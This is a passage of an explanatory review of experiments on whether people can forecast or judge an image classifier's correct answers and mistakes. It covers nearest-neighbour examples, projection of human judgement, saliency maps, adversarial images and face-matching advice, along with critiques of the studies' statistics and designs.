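The benefit could be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose pictures whose neighbours would often belong to the other class, which gave participants many chances to learn from the neighbours. In a collection where the classifier is right more than nine times in ten, most neighbours will probably belong to the same class as the picture and confirm what the viewer already expects, though they might still help with an occasional unusual picture.

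### Worse judgements of the pictures themselves

Seeing neighbours unexpectedly made participants worse at judging whether a picture was about baseball. The group shown neighbours judged 98.9% of pictures correctly before seeing any, but only 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third. The control group stayed at about 98% throughout. Glasgow and colleagues found the problem particularly when the neighbours included pictures from the wrong class. Two pictures accounted for about a third of the extra errors. Only 73% and 56% of the group with neighbours judged them correctly, compared with 99% of the control group.

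The researchers say that participants became "mechanomorphized", meaning they began to see pictures as the machine does. They describe this as the reverse of "effective anthropomorphism", an idea from their 2019 paper. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, explains effective anthropomorphism as the claim that it helps people to start by assuming a machine thinks like a person, and warns that the assumption also leads to wrong forecasts.

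The neighbours may not have changed how participants saw the pictures. Participants were asked whether a picture was about baseball "in some way", and some pictures must have been ambiguous. If someone is unsure about a photograph of a crowd, four baseball pictures beneath it are reasonable evidence that the crowd is watching baseball. Some participants may also have confused the question about their own view with the next one, about the classifier. Researchers could test these explanations by asking for people's own judgement before showing the neighbours.

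Similar examples also influenced people's judgement in earlier studies that Ford and Keane (2022) describe in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. Participants rated a classifier's labels for handwritten digits. Those who saw similar examples still recognised the wrong labels as errors, but rated them as less incorrect than other participants did.

The side effect also makes the improvement in forecasting harder to interpret, because participants who make the same mistake as the classifier can forecast its answer correctly without expecting it to be wrong. In the last block, participants with neighbours misjudged about 0.9 more pictures out of 20 than the control group. If the classifier also got all of those pictures wrong, shared mistakes could explain up to 0.9 of the 1.5-point advantage. The researchers recorded both answers for every picture, so they could check this by counting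 only the classifier's mistakes that participants foresaw after judging the picture correctly.

An aid that helps people forecast a classifier's answers is of little use for catching its mistakes if it also leads people to make the same mistakes.

### Comments on the pictures that fooled the classifier

Participants had to explain at least five forecasts in each block and could explain all 20. The table shows how often they commented in the last two blocks.

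| | Classifier correct | Classifier mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball picture | 52% (TP) | 63% (FN) |
| Other picture | 54% (TN) | 72% (FP) |

Participants wrote these comments before learning the classifier's answer, so they weren't reacting to its mistakes. Something about the pictures themselves, especially the false positives, made people more likely to comment. Forecasting disagreement more often on these pictures can't fully explain this, because participants commented on only 64% of all the pictures where they expected the classifier to disagree with them, compared with 72% of false positives.

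Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the false positives may have prompted participants to think about how the classifier works and perhaps revise their ideas about it. Another possibility is that a picture the classifier mistakes for baseball also looks a little like baseball to people, who then feel they should explain why it isn't. Either way, participants noticed that the picture was unusual, but they may still have forecast that the classifier would get it right. The last two blocks also contained only six false positives, so one or two striking pictures could account for much of the difference.

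The forecasts themselves would be better evidence, because this experiment included the true negatives needed to calculate participants' sensitivity to false positives.

Participants also described in their comments what they thought the classifier was doing. One who did well had expected it to rely on bats and gloves, then decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more. A less successful participant wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Participants with neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about sports equipment. The researchers focused on comments from the best and worst forecasters, so it is difficult to tell whether better ideas led to better scores. With 149 participants, some will do well by luck, and their theories will look better in hindsight.

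### What the confidence ratings show

Glasgow and colleagues analysed confidence only in the last two blocks because participants were still getting used to the task in the first. Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.89 in the control group and 4.75 in the group with neighbours. The researchers conclude that more information lowered confidence.

That conclusion is doubtful because the significance test (p < 0.001) treats the 5,960 ratings as independent, although they came from 149 people who each gave 40. Some people tend to give high ratings and others low ones, so 40 ratings from one person contain much less information than 40 ratings from different people. With the standard correction for grouped data, the difference would not be significant if stable differences between people made up more than about 7% of the variation in ratings, and the true share is probably much larger.

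Participants were only slightly more confident in their right forecasts than in their wrong ones. The published regression implies that forecasts with a confidence of 1 were right about 57% of the time and those with a confidence of 7 about 73%. People may feel surer when they expect the classifier to agree with them, and those forecasts are right more often because the classifier is usually right. The difference in confidence may therefore not reflect any insight into particular pictures.

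At the same level of confidence, the control group was about five percentage points less accurate than the group with neighbours over the two blocks. This is almost exactly the overall difference in accuracy between the groups (65.5% against 70.5%), as expected when their confidence was nearly the same, so the comparison adds little to the finding that the control group forecast less well. The link between confidence and accuracy was also about equally weak in both groups, so the neighbours improved people's forecasts without noticeably improving their sense of which ones to trust.

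Glasgow and colleagues leave open whether participants were overconfident, and the answer depends on how one converts the confidence scale into percentages. If 1 means a 50% chance of being right and 7 means certainty, average confidence was 82% in the control group and 81% in the better-informed group, and both were overconfident, by 17 and 11 points. If 1 means no chance of being right, average confidence was 65% and 63%, so the control group was almost perfectly calibrated and the better-informed group was underconfident by 8 points. The data fit both conversions, but they suggest that the control group was more confident relative to its accuracy, because it was at least as confident as the better-informed group and was right less often.

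### A case where practice did help

Feedback had a much larger effect in a study of visual question answering, in which a program answers written questions about pictures. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to forecast whether the program would answer correctly. Without practice, 88 workers were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting a correct answer. They expected the program to succeed on 75.5% of the questions. These figures imply that they correctly forecast roughly 79% of its successes but only 30% of its failures.

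In a separate test, each participant saw 100 pictures, always with the same question, such as "How many people are there?" Some received feedback on the first 50. Their forecasts for the other 50 were right about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for participants who received no feedback and 58% for the always-right rule.

Only 28 people took part in the comparison, divided between this task and another in which they forecast the program's exact answer. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) is a later version of the paper with the same accuracy figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. In both versions, adding heat maps or the program's own confidence scores to the feedback made no significant difference.

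The program's errors followed simple patterns that people could discover. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it was bad at counting. Participants also saw many more mistakes, because the program was wrong on about 42% of the questions. Fifty rounds of practice would include about 21 mistakes, all on the same question, whereas participants in the baseball experiment had seen only 12 before the last block, half of them false positives and half false negatives. It is hard to work out a pattern from so few cases without help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines a more structured approach, in which people learn a system's failure patterns before they use it.

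Some of the gain may have come from participants learning how often the program failed on a question, without learning when it would fail. If the program almost always gets counting questions wrong, a participant who has noticed this can score very well by forecasting failure every time. The same kind of knowledge helped much less in the baseball experiment, where knowing that the classifier was right 70% of the time could earn a participant no more than 14 points.

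When people had to forecast the program's exact answer from 1,000 possibilities, feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Always guessing the program's usual answer to the question would have scored 31%, so this task is better evidence that people learned something about individual pictures.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a form of practice similar to showing neighbours. Some participants in the exact-answer task practised on sets of 4 to 16 pictures to which the program had given the same answer. They were right 69% of the time during practice, compared with 49% for people who practised on single pictures. But when both groups then forecast answers for single pictures, those who had practised on sets did worse, at 42% against 51%. The researchers think that looking for what the pictures had in common kept people from learning how the program responds to a single picture.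 Once participants in the baseball experiment had seen neighbours, they never had to forecast without them. Their score of 14.3 may therefore reflect the clues on the screen more than lasting knowledge of the classifier. A fourth block without neighbours would have tested this.

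## Whether people assume the machine sees what they see

Projection could explain why people forecast a classifier's correct decisions well and its mistakes badly. A person who projects decides what a picture shows, assumes the classifier will reach the same answer, and forecasts that answer. The table shows the forecasts of someone who judges every picture correctly.

| Outcome | Person's own answer and forecast | Classifier's answer | Forecast right? |
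|---|---|---|---|
| TP | cat | cat | yes |
| TN | no cat | no cat | yes |
| FP | no cat | cat | no |
| FN | cat | no cat | no |

These are the same forecasts that the always-right rule produces, although this person may have no opinion about how reliable the classifier is.

People who expect the classifier to give the same answer they would can forecast a mistake only by making the same mistake. In a task with two possible answers, they therefore forecast its correct decisions as often as they judge those pictures correctly, and its mistakes as often as they misjudge the pictures. The control group in the baseball experiment judged 98% of all pictures correctly. A person with that accuracy who forecast this way would predict about 98% of the classifier's correct decisions and 2% of its mistakes. Participants in that experiment were roughly estimated to have predicted 88% and 22%, a weaker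 form of the same pattern.

### A direct test

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested for projection with 631 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess its answers. Each participant saw 150 images and got no feedback.

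Every picture came with two labels, one of which was true. If the classifier had mislabelled the picture, the other label was its wrong answer. For example, it had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", so participants chose between "barn" and "flagpole". If the classifier had been right, the other label was a category it often confused with the true one. The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The researchers chose 50 pictures that it had labelled correctly and 100 that it had mislabelled.

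A control group of 76 people saw only the picture and the labels. Another 66 also saw four example pictures, two from each category, and a saliency map for each of the five pictures. A method called Bayesian teaching selected the examples by using a computer model as a stand-in for the human learner and searching for examples that would lead this model to the classifier's answer.

| Share of forecasts that were right | Classifier correct | Classifier mistaken | All pictures |
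|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and labels only | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| With examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Projection by someone who judges every picture correctly | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |

The control group's results fall between a coin toss and complete projection, but are better than a mixture of the two would produce. If people judged the pictures correctly, projected their own answer onto the classifier for some and tossed a coin for the rest, their accuracy on its correct decisions and their accuracy on its mistakes would add up to 100%. The control group's figures add up to 118%.

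Participants may have had some idea of which pictures would fool the classifier, but they may also have misjudged some pictures themselves, since some of the choices were hard, such as Norwich terrier or Border terrier. If they misjudged 15% of the pictures that the classifier got right and 33% of those it got wrong, complete projection would produce exactly the control group's results. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out because they never asked participants what the pictures showed. They used the true labels in place of participants' own judgements, on the grounds that people are known to be good at this kind of task. Asking participants for their own answer as well as their forecast of the classifier's, as in the baseball experiment, would have settled the question.

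The researchers also had seven people rate how familiar each pair of categories was. The more familiar the pair, the better participants forecast the classifier's correct decisions and the worse they forecast its mistakes. This fits well with the idea that people project their own answers onto the classifier. Almost everyone can tell a barn from a flagpole and so projects the right answer. With two breeds of terrier, many people will project the wrong breed, which will sometimes match the classifier's mistake.

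If people project their own answer onto the classifier, they should be about as sure of the forecast as they are of what the picture shows. They would then be most confident on clear pictures of familiar things, where they are also least likely to foresee a mistake. Testing this would require confidence ratings for each forecast, but the analysis by Yang and colleagues covers only people's choices.

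### What examples and saliency maps changed

The explanations raised forecasting accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the classifier's mistakes and lowered it by about 6 on its correct decisions. Yang and colleagues conclude that explanations improve forecasts by reducing projection. A signal detection analysis, which is not in the paper, is less favourable to the explanations. Participants who saw them expected many more mistakes but were hardly any better at telling which pictures the classifier would get wrong. The hit rate (mistakes forecast as mistakes) rose from 0.325 to 0.440 and the false-alarm rate (correct decisions forecast as mistakes) rose from 0.147 to 0.211. As a result, sensitivity (d') rose only from 0.60 to 0.65, while the bias measure (c) fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

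A plain warning that the robot was wrong on most of these pictures might have worked just as well. No group received one.

At the rates in the table, the explanations raise people's overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 36% of the pictures. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%. The explanations could still be worth using where failing to foresee a mistake does far more harm than doubting a correct decision.

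The experiment had 15 groups, so the researchers could separate the effects of maps and examples. Maps made participants less likely to choose the true label, whether or not the classifier had chosen it, so they improved forecasts of mistakes and worsened forecasts of correct decisions. In the regressions, the gain was 0.43 log-odds and the loss 0.56, so the maps appear to have changed people's bias and not their sensitivity. Maps also weakened the effect of familiarity, so people became more willing to expect a mistake on pictures they found easy.

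Examples made no significant difference on average. Compared with examples of mixed quality, helpful examples improved forecasts of correct decisions but had no significant effect on forecasts of mistakes. About half of the people who saw examples saw the mixed sets, so the mixed sets must have done some harm for the average effect to be near zero.

### How people read a saliency map

A year later, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, extended projection from the classifier's answers to its reasons. They propose that people compare a saliency map with the parts of the picture they would have pointed to themselves. If the map looks like what they would have marked for "flagpole", they move towards "flagpole". The theory can be written as

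P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label, before the map) × exp(λs).

Here s measures how similar the map is to the one people would draw for that label, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the similarity counts. Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that the classifier will say "barn" and gives "flagpole" 20%. The map then highlights the weathervane on the roof. Its similarity is 0.3 to the regions people would mark for "barn" and 0.8 to those they would mark for "flagpole". If λ is 3, the odds on "flagpole" rise by a factor of exp(3 × 0.5), or about 4.5, and its probability goes from 20% to 53%. (These numbers are invented.)

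The researchers measured each part of the theory with different people. One group of 41 forecast the classifier's answers for 89 pictures without maps, and 46 others forecast them with maps. Two further groups marked the regions that mattered for the true label or for the alternative. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with people's accuracy on each picture. Much of that correlation probably came from the starting probabilities, which the researchers took from the first group's forecasts for the same pictures. The full theory also did better than a version that ignored the maps, by a modest but statistically significant margin, and this comparison is more informative than the correlation.

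If the theory is right, a map can't help people foresee a mistake when it highlights the parts of the image they would have used themselves. If a classifier labels a fox as a cat because of its pointed ears, the map will highlight the ears. A viewer might well have marked the ears as evidence for "fox" too, so the map gives them no reason to change their forecast.

Maps helped more in this experiment than in the earlier one. They improved forecasts by about 14 percentage points on the 59 mistakes and worsened them by about 3 points on the 30 correct decisions, so people got better at telling the two apart. However, the maps made forecasts worse on 33 of the 89 pictures.

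In both experiments, however, the maps revealed part of the answer. The researchers computed the map for each test picture from the label the classifier had chosen, so a map for the barn showed what had counted towards "flagpole". Bayesian teaching also used the classifier's answer to pick the helpful examples. Such aids are available only after the classifier has made its decision. The cat and horse experiment was a fairer test of forecasting because the maps accompanied only the examples, and the benefit there was small and uncertain.

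### Projection or trust in the machine

Without maps, participants in the 2022 experiment expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time. The 2021 control group's figures also work out to 73%. The equivalent figure was 67% for the cat and horse detector and 75.5% for the program that answered questions about pictures. Yang and colleagues treat their 73% as evidence of projection, meaning that people expect the machine to do well because they find the task easy themselves.

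But people who believe that image classifiers are usually right would make the same forecasts. The effect of familiarity fits both explanations, because someone who trusts the classifier still has to work out the right answer, and will do this better for barns and flagpoles than for terriers.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about pictures that are hard for people but easy for the classifier. Faced with two similar terriers, people who project their own difficulty onto the classifier should expect it to struggle, while people who trust it should expect it to succeed. Asking participants to choose between two breeds can't separate these expectations, because unsure participants have to pick one anyway. Researchers could instead ask how likely the classifier is to be right, and compare the answers for pictures that are hard only for people with the answers for pictures that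 are hard only for the classifier.

Telling people the classifier's error rate should correct misplaced trust, but it would do much less to improve the forecasts of people who assume the machine sees what they see. They would still not know which pictures look different to the machine.

### Where human and machine classification differ

Mueller uses the term "cognitive anthropomorphism" for the broader tendency to expect AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. His article is a commentary and doesn't test anyone's forecasts, but it compares classifiers with decades of research on how people categorise things, which suggests where that expectation is most likely to be wrong.

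People recognise objects largely by their three-dimensional shape, and can usually still name an object when it is rotated, set against an unusual background or reduced to a line drawing. All of these changes can affect an image classifier. Blur can also severely impair a classifier, whereas people take in overall shape before detail, so they can tell that a blurred figure is a person even if they can't make out the face. Someone who assumes the classifier sees what they see will therefore be too optimistic about pictures like these, because they can see the cat themselves and don't realise that the odd angle or bad light might matter.

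Classifiers also use categories differently from people. People normally prefer labels at a middle level of detail, such as "pliers" instead of "tool" or "needlenose pliers". The standard set of 1,000 ImageNet categories includes more than 100 kinds of dog and about as many kinds of bird, but no category for "dog" or "bird". A classifier trained on it has to name a particular breed even for a dog unlike any it was trained on. Mueller's laboratory found that choosing the wrong level of category was a major source of errors in the classifiers it tested. People who assume the classifier sees what they see would expect "dog", and a specific breed may make the classifier seem more certain than it is.

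People also learn differently from classifiers. They can pick up a new category from a handful of examples and remember thousands of pictures after seeing each one once, while a classifier usually needs many examples and may even misclassify a picture it was trained on. People who assume a classifier learns as they do will not expect either limitation.

Mueller also notes that classifiers learn from labels people have assigned. Any resemblance to human categories may come from those labels and not from the way the classifier works. This would explain why projection works so well on typical pictures. The classifier has learned to give the human answer for pictures like those it was trained on, but it won't necessarily do so for unusual ones.

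### Forecasting the labels of fooling images

Some evidence seems to show that people can forecast even very strange mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used pictures that other researchers had designed to mislead image networks. Some were abstract patterns that a network labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were ordinary pictures with small changes, such as a daisy labelled "jaguar" because of a patch of altered pixels in one corner.

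Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with about 200 people in each (400 in the last). They told participants that a machine names what is in pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers, and that they would see pictures that had caused such answers. In most of the experiments, participants then had to "think like a machine" and pick the label it had given. The table shows the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, and the average share of answers that matched. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated most of the averages later from the same data, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

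| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
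| Altered handwritten digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's mistakes than researchers had assumed. Their results are still compatible with projection, and one comparison supports it. In the fourth experiment, participants said what they would call each picture, with no mention of guessing a machine's answer. They used the same 48 labels as the previous group, who had tried to think like a machine. The two groups' average agreement with the machine was almost identical, at 10.0% and 10.1%, as one would expect if the previous group had also given their own answers.

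On this reading, projection works for the golden blob. It looks a little like a bagel to people too, so their best guess about the picture is also a reasonable forecast of the classifier's answer.

### The dispute over the fooling images

Dujmović and colleagues object that counting participants who beat chance makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half or more of the pictures.

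Agreement also varied widely from picture to picture. A few of the patterns looked like the object, including one of a chain-link fence. When participants had all the labels to choose from, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues think that people mostly made educated guesses, using simple features such as colour to rule out labels that didn't fit.

They tested this by changing the labels on offer. For ten of the patterns, one group of 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones. These participants picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. Another 100 people chose between the machine's label and three others that shared some visible feature with the picture, and agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above chance. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network had labeled a volcano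 were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had assigned "volcano" more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available.

Other experiments had similar results. When the researchers replaced the patterns with others that the same network put in the same categories, participants' agreement with the network could fall below chance. When they made their own static-like pictures to fool two networks, participants did no better than chance, and no picture produced agreement significantly above chance.

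The journal published its reviewers' comments along with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone is the only reviewer named, and one long set of comments on an earlier draft defends the 2019 paper from its authors' point of view. The reviewer says the 2019 paper aimed to test a claim that such pictures were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that the claim was wrong however one measures agreement, because average agreement was above chance in all of the original experiments. The reviewer compares this to a diet, which one can't call totally ineffective if 95% of people on it lose some weight, even if most lose very little.

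The reviewer also complains that the critics used their own human eyes to pick labels and pictures that would suit their case. In the published paper, 100 other people chose which patterns looked most and least like their category, which partly answers this complaint. The reviewer accepts that participants were at chance on the new static-like pictures, but suggests that human eyes may be too weak to see what the network responds to. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason, because networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as putting an object in an unusual pose.

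Some evidence suggests that people also respond to very small changes in images. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and others in which altered photographs, flashed on a screen for about 70 milliseconds, lowered people's accuracy by less than 10%. More recently, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reported an influence on people.

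The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself. Zhou and Firestone are right that the pictures are not meaningless to people. But forecasting a classifier's answer takes more than a slight advantage over chance, and with 48 labels to choose from, participants were right only one time in ten.

### Choosing a label and expecting a mistake

To forecast a mistake, a person normally has to expect the classifier to get the picture wrong and then work out which wrong label it will give. Zhou and Firestone spared their participants the first step by telling them that the pictures had caused surprising answers. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the options didn't include the digit that the picture originally showed.

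For the daisy image, participants chose between "jaguar", which was the machine's answer, and a random label such as "milk can". Participants who expected the machine to answer "daisy" could not choose that label, but they could still get the question right by deciding that "jaguar" fit the altered patch better than the other label did. If "daisy" had been an option and the instructions had been neutral, many participants would probably have chosen it.

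Yang and colleagues always offered the true label, and their control group picked the classifier's wrong answer 32.5% of the time. Participants who saw photographs with an altered corner picked the classifier's wrong answer 73.5% of the time. The pictures and networks were different, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of offering the true label, but it is in the direction we would expect if people assume the classifier sees what they see.

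The cat and horse experiment tested almost only the first step, because anyone who can see a horse and expects a mistake knows that the detector will report no horse. The fooling-image experiments can't show whether people know when to expect a mistake, because they included no pictures that the machine had classified correctly. A participant who thought the machine would misclassify every picture could have done well.

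### Whether newer models make the same mistakes as people

Projection works better the more a machine's mistakes resemble people's own. Suppose a person and a classifier each misjudge 10% of pictures in a task with two answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a person who projects will correctly forecast 82% of the classifier's answers, but only 10% of its mistakes. If they misjudge exactly the same pictures, the person will forecast every answer correctly but won't notice any of the mistakes, because each wrong answer will look right to them.

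The evidence is mixed on how much people's judgments of images overlap with those of the older networks. Without explanations, participants in the 2021 experiment forecast correct decisions better in categories where the classifier was more accurate, which suggests that people and the network find some of the same categories hard. The overlap can be very small on fooling images. Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 such patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but when people chose between the networks' label and three plausible alternatives, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. These patterns were selected because they fool networks, so they are weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

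*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of vision-language models, which take in pictures and respond in words. On a harder set of pictures, the older models' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while the newer models' descriptions were similar in quality to people's. People who assume a model sees what they see should forecast the newer models better because those models are right more often. But similar average quality doesn't establish that the models make mistakes on the same pictures as people.

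*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) directly measures how much models' mistakes overlap with people's, though for charts and not photographs. The researchers gave several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, six tests of how well people read charts, then checked whether the models and people got the same questions wrong. As a benchmark, they split the human participants into random halves and measured how closely the halves' mistakes matched. Every model fell far short on all six tests. A person who found a question easy therefore had much less reason to expect these models to get it right than to expect another person to. GPT-4V has since been superseded, and newer models may come closer.

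## Judging a classifier's output once it is shown

People who use a classifier usually see its answer and decide whether to accept it, and they rarely have to forecast it. Their reliance is appropriate when they accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so experiments need to count these acceptances and rejections separately.

People who forecast a classifier's decisions well may not be good at judging its output, because knowing how the classifier tends to behave is a poor substitute for seeing the right answer themselves. For example, someone may know that a detector often misses cats in the dark, but if they can't make out a black cat in the shadows, they can't tell whether the detector has missed one.

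### Forecasts and decisions about the same meals

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They simulated an AI that classified plates of food by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of their nutrients, and it was right on 18 of 24 plates. For half of the plates, participants were shown four plates that the AI treated as similar, and for the rest they were shown a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, when the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the plates it treated as similar revealed the error.

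In the forecasting experiment, 183 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, then forecast the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates shown | Ingredients listed |
|---|---|---|
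| Forecasts right, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Forecasts right when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Decisions right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people had to make decisions, seeing similar plates helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes than the other kind of explanation did (p = 0.01), although a designer judging by the forecasts would have concluded that the two kinds were equally good. Each person saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

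Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always forecasting that the AI would be right, 11 points more than they did. If the explanations were wrong only on the six plates that the AI got wrong, participants showed the familiar pattern of forecasting its correct decisions better than its mistakes, getting about 72% of the correct decisions and 40% of the mistakes right.

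Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because forecasting forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can choose how closely to look and tend to avoid mental effort. The tasks also differed in that forecasters knew the right answer and had to work out the AI's, while people making decisions knew the AI's answer and had to work out the right one.

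It is less clear why similar plates worked better. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions. With similar plates, participants sometimes judged the plate first and then used the recommendation as a check, which should give some protection against bad advice. Yet these 11 people followed wrong recommendations more often with similar plates, the opposite of the main result.

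People were right 46% of the time without the AI's advice, 68% when they saw only its recommendations, and 74% when they also saw explanations. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so their own judgement added nothing on average. They caught some of the AI's mistakes but overruled about as many correct answers.

### Wrong predictions that come with an explanation

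*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people believe an image classifier's wrong predictions when they see an explanation. It comprised 19 studies, each with 50 people from Mechanical Turk. On average, participants rated their machine-learning experience between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In one task, participants saw a picture and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. The researchers tested four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from training pictures, for example one bird's wing to another's. The table shows how many predictions participants believed, with the average confidence rating in brackets.

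| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% (2.9) | 67.2% (2.8) |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% (3.0) | 57.6% (2.7) |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% (3.0) | 53.6% (2.4) |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% (2.8) | 62.8% (2.7) |
| Everyday objects, GradCAM | 70.8% (2.9) | 55.2% (2.7) |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 66.0% (2.8) | 64.4% (2.7) |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. With ProtoTree, and with BagNet on everyday objects, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Participants rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether they were overconfident about their own judgement.

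Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. The experiment can't establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. People with little information may tend to accept a prediction as correct, whether or not it comes with an explanation.

Participants had little information to judge by because the researchers hid the class names. Had the names been visible, participants could have ignored the explanation and checked whether the name fitted the picture. Hiding them makes the task a fair test of what the explanations convey, but a poor guide to ordinary use, because a lay user who sees the label "flagpole" on a picture of a barn will usually reject it whatever the heat map shows.

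In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. With GradCAM and BagNet, they also had to pick the class that the classifier had chosen. The two questions had the same correct answer only when the classifier was right. The results for birds were as follows.

| Classifier wrong, four options | Picked the classifier's choice | Picked the correct class |
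|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 53.6% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

GradCAM's heat maps helped people work out what the classifier had decided but barely helped them find the right answer. This is direct evidence that an explanation can reveal a system's decision without helping people judge it. The gap was much smaller on everyday objects, where participants picked the classifier's choice 35.6% of the time and the correct class 30.0%.

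The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may be unfair to those methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for grouping the patches by class and hiding how much each one counted, although many part-prototype classifiers don't work that way. It also objects to asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. Kim and colleagues did greatly simplify both methods, because participants in their pilot studies found the full explanations overwhelming.

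Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked which wrong label it had chosen. This task falls between forecasting and judging, because the workers knew the classifier was wrong but had to guess its answer. Visual explanations lowered the workers' average accuracy by roughly 10%.

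In the barn-and-flagpole experiments by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, saliency maps improved forecasts of mistakes. Participants in those experiments could choose the true label, and the maps made them less inclined to do so. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that the true label was not the answer, so an explanation could help only by pointing to the particular mistake. The two results are compatible if such explanations mostly make people doubt the obvious answer, although the pictures and classifiers also differed.

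### Wrong advice about matching faces

Border officers decide whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph, often with help from software. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on a similar task. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from Facenet, a face-recognition network that was wrong on about 7% of the pairs.

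The first experiment had 94 participants, recruited through German universities. They judged a quarter of the 192 pairs without advice. For the rest they saw Facenet's advice, described as coming from a system that was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Performance was 19 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. The published regression implies that a typical participant judging a typical pair would be right about 95% of the time with right advice and 73% to 80% of the time with wrong advice, depending on the stated accuracy, so people would reject most of the wrong advice. The stated accuracy made no statistically significant difference.

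The advice may not have caused all of the 19-point drop. Facenet's mistakes were always on the same 14 pairs, and faces that a network misjudges may also be hard for people. Kokje and colleagues note that participants did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, but the figure for no advice also includes easy pairs. Every participant judged three or four of the 14 pairs without advice. Comparing those answers with the answers of participants who saw the advice for the same pairs would show how much harm it did.

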